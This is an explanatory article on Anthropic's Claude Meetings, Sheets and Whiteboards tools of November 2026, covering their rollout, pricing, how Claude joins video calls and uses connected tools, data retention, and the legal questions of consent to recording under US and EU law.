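# Claude Meetings, Claude Sheets and Claude Whiteboards, Anthropic's office tools of November 2026

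## What Anthropic released, when, and to whom

Claude Meetings, Claude Sheets and Claude Whiteboards are office tools that the American AI company Anthropic added to its assistant, Claude, in November 2026. Sheets is a spreadsheet, and Whiteboards is a shared board for laying out plans. A team and Claude can edit the same spreadsheet or board. Meetings brings Claude into a video call, where it takes notes and can start on a document while people are still talking. Anthropic opened Sheets and Whiteboards to paying customers on November 10 and began rolling out Meetings on November 12. All three are betas, so features, limits and supported platforms may still change.

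### Claude, its vocabulary and its plans

People use Claude through a website, desktop and phone apps, and other companies' software, mostly by typing requests in ordinary language. In Anthropic's announcements, an artifact is a piece of work that Claude makes and keeps as an editable item inside Claude, such as a document, a slide deck, a board or a sheet. A connector is a link that lets Claude read from another application, such as Google Drive or Salesforce, and sometimes act in it. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches new suits of AI office productivity tools* that over 9,000 applications had connectors. An interactive connector also opens the other application inside Claude, so that the user and Claude can work in it together.

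Individuals can use Claude free or pay for a Pro, Max or Ultra plan. Organizations buy Team or Enterprise plans, on which an admin sets what members may do with Claude (Anthropic calls the most senior admins owners). In the US, Team starts at $25 per person a month, or $20 with annual billing, with a minimum of two members (Blake, 2026, *Claude Meetings Brings Live AI Help to Google Meet*). Each Team member has a usage allowance, which members cannot pool or transfer. An organization can enable usage credits so that people who run out can keep working.

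The Enterprise plan includes everything in Team plus further security and compliance features, but the seat fee covers only access. Anthropic bills all usage separately at API rates, the metered prices developers pay to run Claude in their own programs, according to its *What is the Enterprise plan?* When applied to the new tools, "free" and "counts toward your limits" therefore mean something different to customers who pay by usage than to customers with a fixed allowance.

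### November 10 and November 12

On Tuesday, November 10, Anthropic held a launch event in San Francisco with hundreds of guests, the same day it opened its investor roadshow for a stock market listing. Ami Vora, the chief product officer, told the audience that engineers could now delegate whole tasks to AI, but most other teams still worked largely as before, apart from faster emails and meeting summaries. Forlini reported from the event that the new products were meant to bring those teams the same kind of change.

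That day's post, Anthropic's *Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, and Claude Data* (2026), announced that Whiteboards and Sheets were entering beta. Claude Dashboards, which draws charts from a company's own databases, was leaving beta and being renamed Claude Data. Interactive connectors began rolling out on the web and in the desktop app on all plans, including the free one.

Sources disagree on whether Meetings was available when Anthropic presented it with everything else on November 10. Vonk checked Anthropic's website that day and found the feature marked "coming soon", with no date (*Claude gets Sheets, Whiteboards and Data*, 2026). Forlini's story for Fortune, published at 2:07 p.m. Eastern time, described Meetings as already "in beta for Team and Enterprise plans". A Reuters story, which Deccan Chronicle ran as *Anthropic Brings Claude To Google Meet To Tackle Tasks Live* (2026),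 said it "is launching in beta". *Anthropic Launches New Workplace Features To Take On Microsoft and Google* (2026), Slashdot's digest of a TechCrunch report, also describes Meetings as available in beta.

At least one outlet, EconoTimes, reported both versions. Its *Anthropic Plans Claude Meetings to Produce Notes and Revise Work Files* (2026), published about two hours after Forlini's story, attributed "coming soon" to Anthropic and the report of a beta to Reuters and Axios. Levytam (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets and Whiteboards, Previews Meetings*, kept to Anthropic's wording.

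Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Meetings, now in beta* (2026), dated November 12, describes the feature as "starting to roll out". An entry of the same date in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) lists Meetings as rolling out on Team and Enterprise plans in Claude and Claude Desktop. Anthropic's *Articles*, the dated list of posts on its website, gives the same date for Meetings and dates Sheets, Whiteboards and interactive connectors to November 10.

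Anthropic announced Meetings on November 10 and began releasing it on November 12, which is why pages date it differently. It is unclear why so many reporters wrote "beta" on the first day. Most likely, Anthropic briefed them on the version it was about to ship, and then either the website wasn't updated in time or the rollout was delayed.

November 12 is the earliest date a customer could have had Meetings. Digital Matters' *Claude Meetings in Google Meet* (2026), which describes the feature as of November 16, warned that not every organization would see it yet. The release notes alone don't fully document the launch, because in mid-November they had an entry for Meetings but none for Sheets, Whiteboards or Dashboards.

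### Who gets the tools, and at what price

The defaults differ between Team and Enterprise, and Claude Data follows a different rule from the other products. For Meetings, the fullest accounts come from Digital Matters, which worked from Anthropic's help page, and Sugue's *Anthropic launches Claude Meetings for live video calls* (2026). For the other products, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Adds Shared Team Tools as Claude Data Leaves Beta* (2026) covers the defaults, and Quintet's *Claude Takes on Google Workspace With Sheets and Whiteboards* (2026) covers usage limits.

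| | Claude Meetings | Claude Sheets | Claude Whiteboards | Claude Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release status | Beta, rolling out since November 12, 2026 | Beta since November 10, 2026 | Beta since November 10, 2026 | Generally available since November 10, 2026; live sharing and certified queries still in beta |
| Eligible plans | Team and Enterprise | All paid plans | All paid plans | All paid plans |
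| Default on Team | On | On | On | On |
| Default on Enterprise | Off | Off | Off | Scheduled to switch on November 19, 2026 |
| Price | No extra charge during the beta for notes, transcripts and answers that use no connected tool; artifacts made in calls free through February 10, 2027 | No extra charge announced | No extra charge announced | No separate price in launch coverage |
| Use counts against plan limits | Yes for answers that use a connected tool; no for notes, transcripts and other answers | Yes | Yes | Not specified in launch coverage |

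A whiteboard that Claude draws during a call is free through February 10, 2027, exactly three months after the San Francisco event, but the same whiteboard made in an ordinary conversation uses up part of the member's allowance. Neither Sugue nor Blake reported what Anthropic will charge for artifacts from calls after that date. Blake warned that answers drawing on connected tools can add charges, which could affect a team that plans to have Claude look up figures in every meeting. An Enterprise customer on metered billing has no allowance, so these lookups should appear on its bill.

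A Team organization gets Meetings as soon as the rollout reaches it, unless an owner has turned the feature off. In an Enterprise organization, Meetings stays off until an owner turns it on, either for everyone or, through custom roles, for some members only. Even when Meetings is on, members have to connect Google Calendar before they can pick a call for Claude to join. Digital Matters pointed out that an owner has to allow that connection for the whole organization.

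Claude Data is the exception on Enterprise. Anthropic planned to turn it on automatically nine days after the launch unless admins opted out. Vonk objected that admins could change the setting "provided they know in time", which seems a fair complaint because the product connects to a company's data warehouse.

Some organizations cannot join the Meetings beta even if their admin wants to. Sugue listed customers with zero data retention (an arrangement under which Anthropic does not store what they send), customers with a configuration for HIPAA (the US law on the privacy of health records), and customers who manage their own encryption keys. These organizations have unusually strict rules about data, and Meetings works by saving a transcript. A hospital or a bank may therefore be unable to use Meetings, while people at other organizations have it by default.

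The beta also works only with Google Meet, Google's video-call service. Anthropic has promised support for other platforms without naming them or giving a date, so companies that hold their calls on Zoom or Microsoft Teams cannot use Meetings yet. Digital Matters found no statement from Anthropic on whether it limits the feature by region or language. Vonk, writing from the Netherlands, could not tell from the November 10 posts whether everything was available in the European Union immediately.

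### From exported files to work that stays in Claude

Anthropic released the November tools after 14 months of moving Claude closer to office software. The dates below come from Anthropic's release notes unless another source is named. On September 9, 2025, Claude became able to create and edit Excel spreadsheets, PowerPoint decks, documents and PDFs in its app. Anthropic extended this to Pro subscribers and to phones on September 29. Users got an ordinary file to open and finish in another program.

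Anthropic then released Claude add-ins for Microsoft Excel and PowerPoint. Claude for Excel reached all Max, Team and Enterprise users as a beta on November 24, 2025, with support for charts and pivot tables. Claude for PowerPoint followed on February 5, 2026. From March 11, the two add-ins could share a conversation, so Claude could draw on its work in the spreadsheet when working on the slides.

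Claude Cowork instead takes the approach of Claude Code, Anthropic's earlier tool for carrying out long programming jobs with little supervision, and applies it to office work, with direct access to the files on the user's computer. Anthropic released Cowork on January 12, 2026, as a research preview for Max subscribers with Apple computers, and extended it to Pro subscribers four days later. It became generally available on macOS and Windows on April 9. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* introduced controls that let companies turn Cowork on for specific teams, cap each group's spending and track who was using it. Anthropic began releasing web and mobile versions in July.

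Meanwhile, Anthropic was adding tools for finished work to Claude itself. It released Claude Design, for prototypes, slides and one-page layouts, on April 17. From June 12, users could highlight a passage in a draft beside the chat and type a change for Claude to make there. Claude Tag, released on June 23, let Team and Enterprise customers give Claude tasks from within Slack, the workplace messaging service. On September 16 Anthropic added Claude Slides and Claude Docs, which is for documents that a team and Claude keep writing together. Both were available on every plan, including the free one, though as betas on Enterprise. Claude Dashboards is missing from the release notes, but Anthropic's post of November 10 dates its beta to October and describes it as a way to ask questions about company data held in systems such as Amazon Redshift and BigQuery.

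By November 2026, users could already keep text documents and slides in Claude, but mostly not spreadsheets or brainstorming boards. Anthropic gave this gap as the reason for the new products. Working on a project with Claude had often meant moving the output to another program, where Claude could not see people's later changes as they made them. Now documents, boards, sheets and dashboards "can stay in Claude", where the whole team can edit them.

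In September 2025, for example, Claude could produce a hiring budget as an Excel file but couldn't see the changes colleagues later made to it. Two months later, a user could open the file in Excel and have Claude work on it there. With Sheets, the budget can stay in Claude as an artifact, where colleagues can edit the cells and Claude can continue from the current version. Quintet made the same distinction between the new tools, which are part of Claude, and Anthropic's add-on for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides, which edits Google's files. A document or board started in a Meetings call also becomes an artifact in Claude.

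This is only a partial break, since Docs had offered shared editing for two months and the older routes remain open. Anthropic describes Sheets as simple for now and directs people who need all of Excel's functions to an export or to Claude for Excel. The change is in where work ends up by default. Vonk argued that after six months of use, a team's edit history, comments and shared links are in Claude, which makes leaving harder even though the export button works.

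In September Anthropic began merging Cowork with ordinary chat, so that users no longer choose a mode before giving Claude a task. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic låter Claude delta i Google Meet och slår ihop chatt* (2026), the company planned to turn on the merged version for Team organizations on December 1, 2026, unless an owner opted out. Interactive connectors, which let users open other applications inside Claude, appear only in accounts that have the merged version, so many Team customers probably couldn't use them until December, three weeks after the event that announced them.

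## How Claude takes part in a video call

On a video call, several people share the same Claude, unlike in an ordinary conversation, where one user types a request and reads the reply. The people on the call mostly talk to each other, so Claude has to work out when someone is addressing it, who that person is and where to put the answer. Many of Anthropic's rules for Claude Meetings deal with these problems.

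Nearly all public information about how the feature works comes from Anthropic. Blake and Sugue drew on Anthropic's launch post and setup guide, and Techkoll drew on the company's help page and a report by the tech site The Decoder. None of them describes trying Claude on a call, so the steps below describe Anthropic's design, and real calls may go less smoothly.

### Getting Claude into the call

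A user connects Google Calendar to Claude, then opens the calendar on Claude's website and adds Claude to a particular meeting. Users can instead turn on auto-join, which brings Claude into their calls without a separate request each time. Blake noted an option to exclude one-on-one calls. Claude can stay for up to eight hours, and users can pause or remove it.

Colleagues on the calendar invite can open the meeting page, which holds the notes, the transcript and anything Claude built. Claude therefore probably needs the calendar connection to know who may see these results, as well as which call to join.

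According to Anthropic, Claude joins a call when someone "adds it or has auto-join on". Read literally, this means one person's auto-join setting is enough to bring Claude into a call with ten people. Anthropic asks the person who adds Claude to tell the others beforehand. If that doesn't happen, they find out when Claude appears in the participant list and posts a notice in the call's chat. By default, Claude stays out of calls with outside guests.

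### Listening, watching and answering

During the call, Claude follows the conversation and what is on screen. It saves a transcript, a summary and what Anthropic calls "screen descriptions", but no audio. The descriptions are presumably written accounts of whatever someone is presenting, such as a slide or a spreadsheet. They matter because people on calls often talk about things they can all see, and a remark like "Let's cut this one by half" is hard to understand from the transcript alone if the number was on a slide.

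Anthropic doesn't explain in its launch post how often Claude looks at the screen or how much detail it writes down. Until someone tests this, reading an important figure aloud would be safer than assuming Claude noted it from a dense table.

People can ask Claude a question aloud or in the meeting chat. Either way, Claude answers in writing by default. Blake said this is because a typed answer doesn't interrupt the call. A spoken answer takes up everyone's time, including that of people who didn't want it. People can read a written answer when they are ready and copy figures from it, although someone who is busy presenting may miss it. "By default" implies that Claude can also speak, but Anthropic doesn't explain in the post how to turn that on.

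Claude can also take on longer jobs during the call. Anthropic's release notes list documents, whiteboards and slides. Fortune introduced Forlini's story by calling Claude an "active, visible teammate". "Active" seems generous because, although Claude writes the notes and action items without a prompt, in Anthropic's example it starts every other job only after someone asks.

### Permission to use connected tools

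Claude can answer some questions from the call itself, such as what the team decided about a venue ten minutes ago. For others it needs a connector, for example to find a budget in Google Drive. Anthropic's rule is that Claude uses each person's connected tools with that person's permission.

Claude has, in effect, the same access as whoever is asking. According to Anthropic's guidance on the Google Calendar connector, Claude reads only the account that the user connected, and the user's existing calendar permissions still apply. If other connectors work the same way, a finance manager and an intern could ask Claude the same question on the same call and get different results. Claude would search files that the manager can open, but it might find nothing for the intern.

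Claude asks a person for approval the first time their request needs a connected tool, and that approval applies from then on. Anthropic doesn't specify in the launch post whether the approval covers all of the person's tools or only the one needed for that request, or how to withdraw it.

For now, whenever someone makes a request aloud, Claude asks to confirm who is speaking, because it uses that person's access to connected tools. A typed message arrives under the sender's name, but Claude has to match a voice to a person, and several people may be sharing one microphone in a meeting room. If Claude guessed wrong, it could open the finance manager's files to answer the intern. The confirmation seems to apply only to requests that need a connected tool, because in Anthropic's example Claude starts a document on a spoken request without confirming who is speaking.

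The repeated check is about identity, regardless of how sensitive the information is. Oddly, this means that someone who asks aloud gets a prompt and a moment to reconsider each time, while someone who types gets no prompt after the first yes, even if the question is about a colleague's pay. Anthropic's "for now" suggests that it would like to drop the spoken check eventually, which would remove that moment to reconsider.

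The check also depends on people reading the prompt. Suppose the intern asks a question aloud and Claude attributes it to the finance manager. If the manager has approved a dozen such prompts that week and approves this one without reading it, Claude would search the manager's files for the intern. Anthropic gives no figure in the post for how often Claude confuses speakers, so it is hard to judge how likely this is.

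### Anthropic's example: planning a customer event

In the launch post, Anthropic describes an imaginary meeting where a team plans a customer event. The table follows that meeting step by step and adds the access rules from elsewhere in the post.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who sees it | Who can edit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a plan | The spoken request "Claude, start a doc for this plan" and the discussion so far | A draft plan | Colleagues on the invite | Colleagues on the invite |
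| Checking last year's cost | A question, the asker's approval and data from the asker's connected tools | The figure, posted in the meeting chat, and a comparison with the current plan | Everyone on the call sees the chat | Anthropic describes no way to edit the answer |
| Laying out the schedule | A request and the discussion of timing | A whiteboard | Colleagues on the invite | Colleagues on the invite |
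| Sharing a recap | A request before the meeting ends | A recap | The team | Not specified |
| After the call | The transcript and everything Claude made | A meeting page with the notes, action items, plan and whiteboard | Colleagues on the invite, plus anyone in the organization who is given access | Colleagues on the invite can edit what Claude made |

Nobody has to dictate the plan, because Claude has been following the call since it joined. But the draft covers only what the team has said so far, so it may include an idea that the group later drops. Teammates can edit the document while the conversation continues. Anthropic says Claude builds documents with the team live but doesn't specify whether it revises a draft unprompted as the discussion moves on, so a team would be wise to ask for an update before the call ends.

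The cost lookup is the only step that brings in information from outside the meeting. If last year's event cost twice what the team plans to spend, everyone learns this while they are still setting the budget.

Claude asks for approval before it looks up the figure, so the person who approves may not have seen what they are about to share. Anthropic also doesn't make clear whether the comparison with the current plan appears in the chat, the document or both. A figure in the document would remain visible after the call to everyone with access to the meeting page.

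The schedule goes on a whiteboard, which the team edits alongside the plan. If both contain the event date, someone may change it in one and forget the other. Anthropic doesn't describe any automatic link between the two.

Someone then asks Claude to share a recap with the team. Anthropic's example doesn't make clear where this recap appears. It may be separate from the recap email that Blake described, which goes to invited colleagues in the organization after the call and links to the meeting page.

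Access to the meeting page depends on the invite, so a colleague who was invited but skipped the call can still read the transcript. Someone who joined without being on the invite apparently can't, unless somebody shares the page. Sugue described the page as open to people who took part in the meeting, who are usually but not always the people invited.

Weeks later, people can still ask Claude about meetings they were part of, for example to find out what the team agreed about catering.

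### When the answer is private

Anthropic's example is an easy case, because everyone planning an event can probably be told what the last one cost. Suppose instead that a department head is on a call with six colleagues to discuss next year's staffing, and has already connected a personnel system to Claude and approved its use on an earlier call. The department head types a question about a senior analyst's salary. Claude finds the figure and posts it in the chat, where all six colleagues, possibly including the analyst, can read it.

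Claude would have followed every rule that Anthropic describes in the launch post.

Those rules mainly restrict what Claude can look up. If the personnel connector respects existing permissions, Claude can find only what the department head could already open. The six colleagues couldn't get the salary by asking Claude themselves, since it would use their own accounts. According to Anthropic's release notes, admins at Enterprise customers have also been able, since May 2026, to control which connectors, and which individual tools within a connector, each role may use. A company could use this to keep Claude away from payroll data, but the notes describe a general control, so it would probably also stop the department head from looking up salaries with Claude in private.

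Protection is much weaker once Claude has found the answer. Anthropic warns that everyone on the call can see an answer in the chat, so the asker has to consider who is present. It doesn't describe a preview, a private reply or any check that the other participants are allowed to see the same data. The approval covers looking something up, and people could easily give it without realizing they were also agreeing to show everyone the result. If the department head had asked aloud, Claude would at least have asked for confirmation first.

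Under the rules on outside guests, Claude shouldn't show one client what another pays. By default it isn't on calls with clients. If an admin has allowed it on them, Claude posts its notice in the chat but doesn't reply there. The remaining risk is mostly of leaks among colleagues. Leaking a price to a colleague is less serious than leaking it to a customer, but colleagues are often the people who shouldn't know about a salary, a planned layoff or the reason for someone's medical leave.

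A salary that Claude gives in a chat answer can also spread after the call. If someone reads it aloud, it becomes part of the transcript. If it ends up in the notes or a document, invited colleagues who missed the call can see it, and so can others in the organization if someone shares the page with them. Blake reported that the page stays within the organization, but that doesn't keep the salary from colleagues. Anthropic doesn't specify in the post whether Claude's chat answers go into the notes automatically.

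The simplest precaution is to ask the question in a private conversation with Claude in another window. It would be better if Claude showed answers from connected tools to the asker first, with a button to post them to the call. This would add a few seconds to each lookup, which seems acceptable when personnel or pricing data is involved.

### Google Meet and the wait for other platforms

By December 2, three weeks into the beta, Anthropic's list of posts included no announcement of the other video platforms the company had promised.

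Links to other meeting software also weren't ready at launch on November 12. Anthropic said in its launch post that users would "soon" be able to send a transcript to the tools their teams already use, and named Gong, Attention, Granola, Fireflies.ai and Otter. Sugue added Plaud to the list and described the links as part of the rollout.

### The ordinary method: giving Claude a finished transcript

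People who use Zoom or Microsoft Teams, or who have an individual Claude plan, still need another program to capture the call. Syracuse University's guide for staff and students, *Meeting Summaries with Claude*, tells users to generate a transcript with Zoom, Teams or another transcription tool and then upload the text. The university prefers transcripts from Zoom and Teams because those programs already notify participants.

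*Claude Meetings* (Chan, 2026) gives fuller instructions. Chan writes for Tactiq, which sells a transcription tool and benefits when people can't use Anthropic's, but the method works with any transcript. The user exports the transcript, preferably with speaker names and timestamps, and attaches it to a conversation with Claude or pastes it in. They then describe the minutes they want and check the draft against the transcript before sending it. Chan's sample request asks Claude to mark missing details as "not specified" and to separate suggestions from confirmed commitments. The second instruction would help with the idea that someone raised in minute five and the group later dropped. People starting a document by voice could ask for the same thing, but few will think of it during a discussion.

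A connector removes the need to upload each file. Zoom's connector lets Claude search past meetings and retrieve their transcripts, summaries and recordings. Claude can also use a connector to work with many calls at once. MeetGeek's *Meeting Notes in Claude*, a guide from a company that sells a meeting recorder, suggests having Claude draft a proposal from the last three calls with a client, or group two months of customer interviews by theme. Claude's access may depend on the other company's pricing as well as Anthropic's. Chan explained that on Tactiq's free and Pro plans, Claude can search and list meetings but can't read the full transcripts.

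Suppose the team meets on Zoom to plan the customer event, and the organizer uploads the transcript to Claude that evening. The organizer asks for a plan, then has Claude look up last year's cost through a connector. Only the organizer sees the figure, and they can decide whom to tell. But the team has already agreed on a budget without it, and may need another meeting if that budget is far too low.

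Claude Meetings shows everyone the answer immediately, which makes it better than the older method for the event budget but worse for the analyst's salary.

The older method also gives Claude the whole discussion before it starts writing, so it can take later changes of mind into account. A plain transcript lacks the screen descriptions that Claude makes during a call, but the user can also upload the original slides, which are likely to be more reliable than Claude's descriptions of them.

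Teams with Claude Meetings can combine the two approaches by letting Claude take notes during the call, asking it aloud only for things that everyone may see, and saving the rest for a private conversation afterward. They would still get the transcript without exporting or uploading anything, but would have to wait for some answers.

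## Recording, consent and outside guests

Claude Meetings turns a conversation into a written record that colleagues can search weeks later. Some people in that record may never have used Claude or agreed to Anthropic's terms.

### What remains after the call

Claude saves a transcript, a summary and screen descriptions but no audio, so nobody can replay a disputed moment. If the transcript shows a manager approving a budget that the manager remembers rejecting, the only other evidence is people's memory. OpenAI's similar tool also keeps no audio, deleting it immediately after transcription, according to *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*. Microsoft has an optional AI meeting recap that saves only a summary, without a recording or transcript (Microsoft, 2026). The summary stays in the organizer's online storage for 120 days unless an admin changes the period or the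 organizer deletes it sooner.

In Claude Meetings, colleagues on the invite can edit what Claude made, but Anthropic doesn't make clear whether they can also edit the transcript. Outside guests can't open the meeting page, so they can't check how Claude wrote down their words unless someone sends them a copy.

### How long Anthropic keeps it

Anthropic's main retention documents don't cover meeting transcripts, so customers have to infer the rules for transcripts from the rules for conversations and artifacts. The table draws on Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*.

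| Data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Conversations on Team | Until someone deletes them, then up to 30 days in back-end systems |
| Conversations and artifacts on Enterprise | Indefinitely by default, or for a period that an owner sets (at least 30 days after the last activity) |
| Conversations that safety systems flag as breaking Anthropic's usage policy | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores for flagged conversations | Up to 7 years |
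| Data that users submit with feedback, such as a thumbs-down | 5 years |
| Anything the law requires Anthropic to keep | As long as the law requires |

Only Enterprise customers can set a period for automatic deletion. Team customers get Meetings by default, and their transcripts will probably accumulate unless people remember to delete them.

Anthropic usually deletes artifacts separately from the conversation that produced them, and an artifact's retention period restarts whenever someone opens or edits it. If Meetings works the same way, deleting a transcript could leave behind a plan that Claude wrote from it.

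When it announced the Enterprise plan, Anthropic promised, "We do not train Claude on your conversations and content." This wording is broad enough to cover transcripts, but it predates Meetings, and the privacy section of the Meetings launch post doesn't repeat it. A Team customer would need to check its own contract for the same promise. However, under its retention document, Anthropic may anonymize an organization's data for research or statistics and keep it longer if the customer's contract permits.

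### When someone from outside is on the call

Anthropic's launch post covers three situations:

1. The invite includes an outside guest. By default, Claude stays out of the call, apparently even if the guest never turns up.
2. Nobody from outside was on the invite, but a guest joins partway through. By default, Claude leaves. The transcript up to that point presumably stays on the meeting page.
3. An admin has allowed Claude on calls with guests. Claude joins and posts its notice in the chat, but doesn't reply there. What the guests say goes into the notes and transcript.

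It is unclear which plans these defaults apply to. Anthropic doesn't distinguish between Team and Enterprise in the launch post, and Sugue repeated that version on November 16. But Digital Matters, describing the feature as of the same day from Anthropic's help page, listed calls with guests as "allowed" by default on Team and off only on Enterprise. Anthropic may have changed the Team default after the launch, or either the launch post or the help page may be wrong.

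The help page is more specific, so Team owners should assume guests are allowed until they check the setting, which is under Products in the organization settings. If the help page is right, Claude could already be transcribing a small company's calls with clients without anyone in charge having decided to allow it.

### Consent to recording in the United States

The federal Wiretap Act lets someone record a conversation if one party to it consents, and the person recording can be that party. This doesn't apply if the purpose of the recording is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). Most states have a similar rule, but some, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, generally require everyone in a private conversation to consent.

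Video calls often cross state lines. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied California's all-party consent rule to a brokerage that had recorded calls with Californian clients from its office in Georgia, where one party's consent is enough. A company's call may therefore fall under the stricter rule if even one colleague joins from California.

Section 632 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) prohibits using a device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. A conversation isn't confidential if the people in it should reasonably expect that someone may overhear or record it. Section 631 prohibits, among other things, reading or learning the contents of a communication in transit without everyone's consent. People can sue for $5,000 per violation without proving any loss.

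A party to a conversation can't eavesdrop on it, so suits under section 631 often depend on whether a software company counts as an outsider. Under the "extension" approach, the company is like a tape recorder in its customer's hands, as long as it doesn't use the conversations for its own purposes. Under the stricter "capability" approach, it is an outsider if it can use them for its own purposes, even if it never does.

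Judge Susan Illston took the stricter approach in August 2025, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). Eliza Taylor had sued ConverseNow, whose AI handled her phone order to Domino's. Illston let the whole complaint proceed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that she relied partly on ConverseNow's website and privacy policy, which described a "self-learning system" that processed millions of live conversations a month.

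In November 2025 another federal court in California refused to dismiss a CIPA claim against Invoca, which makes AI software for call centers. But Holland & Knight (2026) cautioned that courts had ruled for both sides in such cases without setting a clear line. The state legislature has passed a bill, SB 690, that would restrict private suits under CIPA. According to Duane Morris' *Pixel Tracking Lawsuits Under CIPA Restricted by Passage of California SB 690*, the bill concerns online tracking claims under a different section, so it probably wouldn't help the makers of notetakers.

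### The European Union's rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, including transcripts that name the speakers. An organization needs a legal basis for making such a transcript. Consent is one possible basis, but it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and silence doesn't count as consent.

European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, so a company would more likely rely on its "legitimate interests" than on consent. It has to weigh those interests against the interests and rights of the people on the call. It must still tell them what it is collecting and why, and keep the data no longer than it needs to. That last requirement is hard to reconcile with keeping everything indefinitely by default.

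People have the right to ask for a copy of their personal data and, in some cases, for its deletion. A guest who can't open the meeting page could ask for a copy to find out what words are attributed to them in the transcript.

### The lawsuits against notetakers

Otter.ai makes a transcription tool that joins calls on Google Meet, Zoom and Microsoft Teams. Justin Brewer, a California resident, sued the company in federal court on August 15, 2025, under federal and California law (*Brewer v. Otter.ai*, 2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Sued Under Wiretap Laws Over Meeting Transcription Tool* (2025), Brewer argued that Otter records conversations as a third party without sufficient consent from participants.

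The case later became a consolidated class action. The plaintiffs also allege that Otter used recordings to improve its products and train AI models without adequate disclosure. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), Otter argued that it can't be a third party intercepting the call because it only provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host. Otter also argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury concrete enough for a federal lawsuit.

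At a hearing on August 3, 2026, Judge Eumi Lee was "not persuaded" by the argument about injury, Miller (2026) reported in *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation*. Later that month, the judge dismissed part of the case. According to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026), the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged unauthorized computer access or, for several of them, a reasonable expectation of privacy. The claims about real-time interception, third-party eavesdropping and the collection of biometric voice data survived.

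At this stage a judge decides only whether the plaintiffs would have a plausible case if their allegations were true, not whether Otter broke the law. But Lee's reason for keeping the eavesdropping claim matters to every company in the business. Baird Holm explained that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes, including developing AI models. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) warned before the ruling that the same theories could extend to other consumer products that collect user data and train AI on it.

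Granola, another notetaker, captures sound from the user's computer, so it doesn't appear in the participant list. In July 2026 plaintiffs filed a proposed class action against Granola in the same federal court, alleging that the company deliberately designed its product to work without notifying everyone on the call.

In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp.*, filed in Illinois in December 2025, Katelin Cruz alleged that Fireflies.ai's notetaker collected her voiceprint during an online meeting, although she had no account and hadn't agreed to it. Illinois requires companies to get a written release before collecting someone's voiceprint.

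Anthropic's list of partners to which users will be able to send transcripts includes Otter, Granola and Fireflies.ai. A company that is satisfied with Anthropic's terms would also need to check each partner's terms before sending it transcripts.

### Does a notice in the chat amount to consent?

In California, notifying guests of the recording would often be enough. The court in *Kearney* explained that a business wouldn't violate the recording law if it told everyone at the start of a call that it intended to record. Someone who sees such a notice and keeps talking has arguably consented, and can hardly claim they didn't expect to be recorded. Claude's name in the participant list also helps. Anthropic is in a much better position than Granola on this point.

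The notice works only for people who see it. Someone who dials in by phone sees neither the chat nor the participant list. A presenter may have the chat closed, and a late arrival may miss a message that Claude posted before they joined. A guest would also learn much less from "Claude has joined" than from a message explaining that Claude is making a transcript, who can read it and how long it will be kept. Anthropic doesn't quote the notice in its launch post.

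Joining a call as a participant didn't protect Otter from the eavesdropping claim either. A person may agree to the host having notes without agreeing to the software company using the conversation. Anthropic's promise not to train on customers' content, which is the opposite of ConverseNow's statements about self-learning, probably helps Anthropic more here than the notice does. Still, a court that takes the capability approach could ask what Anthropic is able to do with transcripts, and a plaintiff's lawyer would point to the clause on anonymized research data.

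People also need a realistic way to refuse. Some notetakers let any participant pause the transcription, while others give only the host or subscriber control, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*. Users can remove Claude through the meeting page, but guests can't open that page, and it isn't clear whether Claude would leave if a guest told it to. A supplier who objects may have to interrupt an important customer or hang up.

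In the EU, a chat notice could help a company meet its duty to inform people, but it wouldn't establish consent, because staying silently on a call isn't an unambiguous yes.

### Does it matter that Claude keeps no audio?

Keeping a transcript but no audio makes less difference than it might seem. Section 631 of the California Penal Code covers learning the contents of a communication in transit, which software can do without storing any sound. Section 632 covers eavesdropping as well as recording. The GDPR applies to a named person's words in text just as it does to their voice. A transcript may also be worse than audio for someone whose private remark spreads around an office, because colleagues can search for the remark instead of playing an hour-long recording.

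Deleting the audio reduces some risks. A thief who got into the account would have no recordings to clone anyone's voice from. Germany's criminal code specifically prohibits unauthorized sound recordings of private speech, so storing only text might help there, although Claude still has to process the sound to transcribe it.

It might also help with claims like Cruz's, but only partly, because the Illinois law covers voiceprints whether or not the company keeps the recording they came from. Anthropic doesn't mention voiceprints in the launch post. Claude asks who is speaking before it uses someone's connected tools, which suggests that it doesn't rely on recognizing voices, at least for that purpose.

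### Who should have to ask

Anthropic tells users to make sure, before they add Claude or turn on auto-join, that everyone on their calls "is OK with being transcribed".

There is a reasonable case for this. The host usually knows who is coming, where they are and how sensitive the subject is, while Anthropic may know only some names and email addresses. An employer can set a written policy for its staff, which would be less tiresome than a prompt at the start of every call. Recording laws also generally put the duty to get consent on whoever records, and people have been asking for permission to record for decades.

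But Anthropic chose the defaults, and auto-join brings Claude into calls the user may not have considered individually. Many users won't know that one Californian on the call can change the legal position. If they get consent wrong, the transcript may include the words of guests who have no agreement with Anthropic and can't see the result. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* advised both makers of such tools and companies that use them to check whether their approach to consent covers participants who aren't users.

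The host should probably still ask for consent, but Anthropic could make this much harder to forget. For example, Claude could add a line to the calendar invite, or wait to start transcribing until the host confirms that everyone has agreed. On calls with guests, waiting for confirmation would be worth the few seconds it takes.

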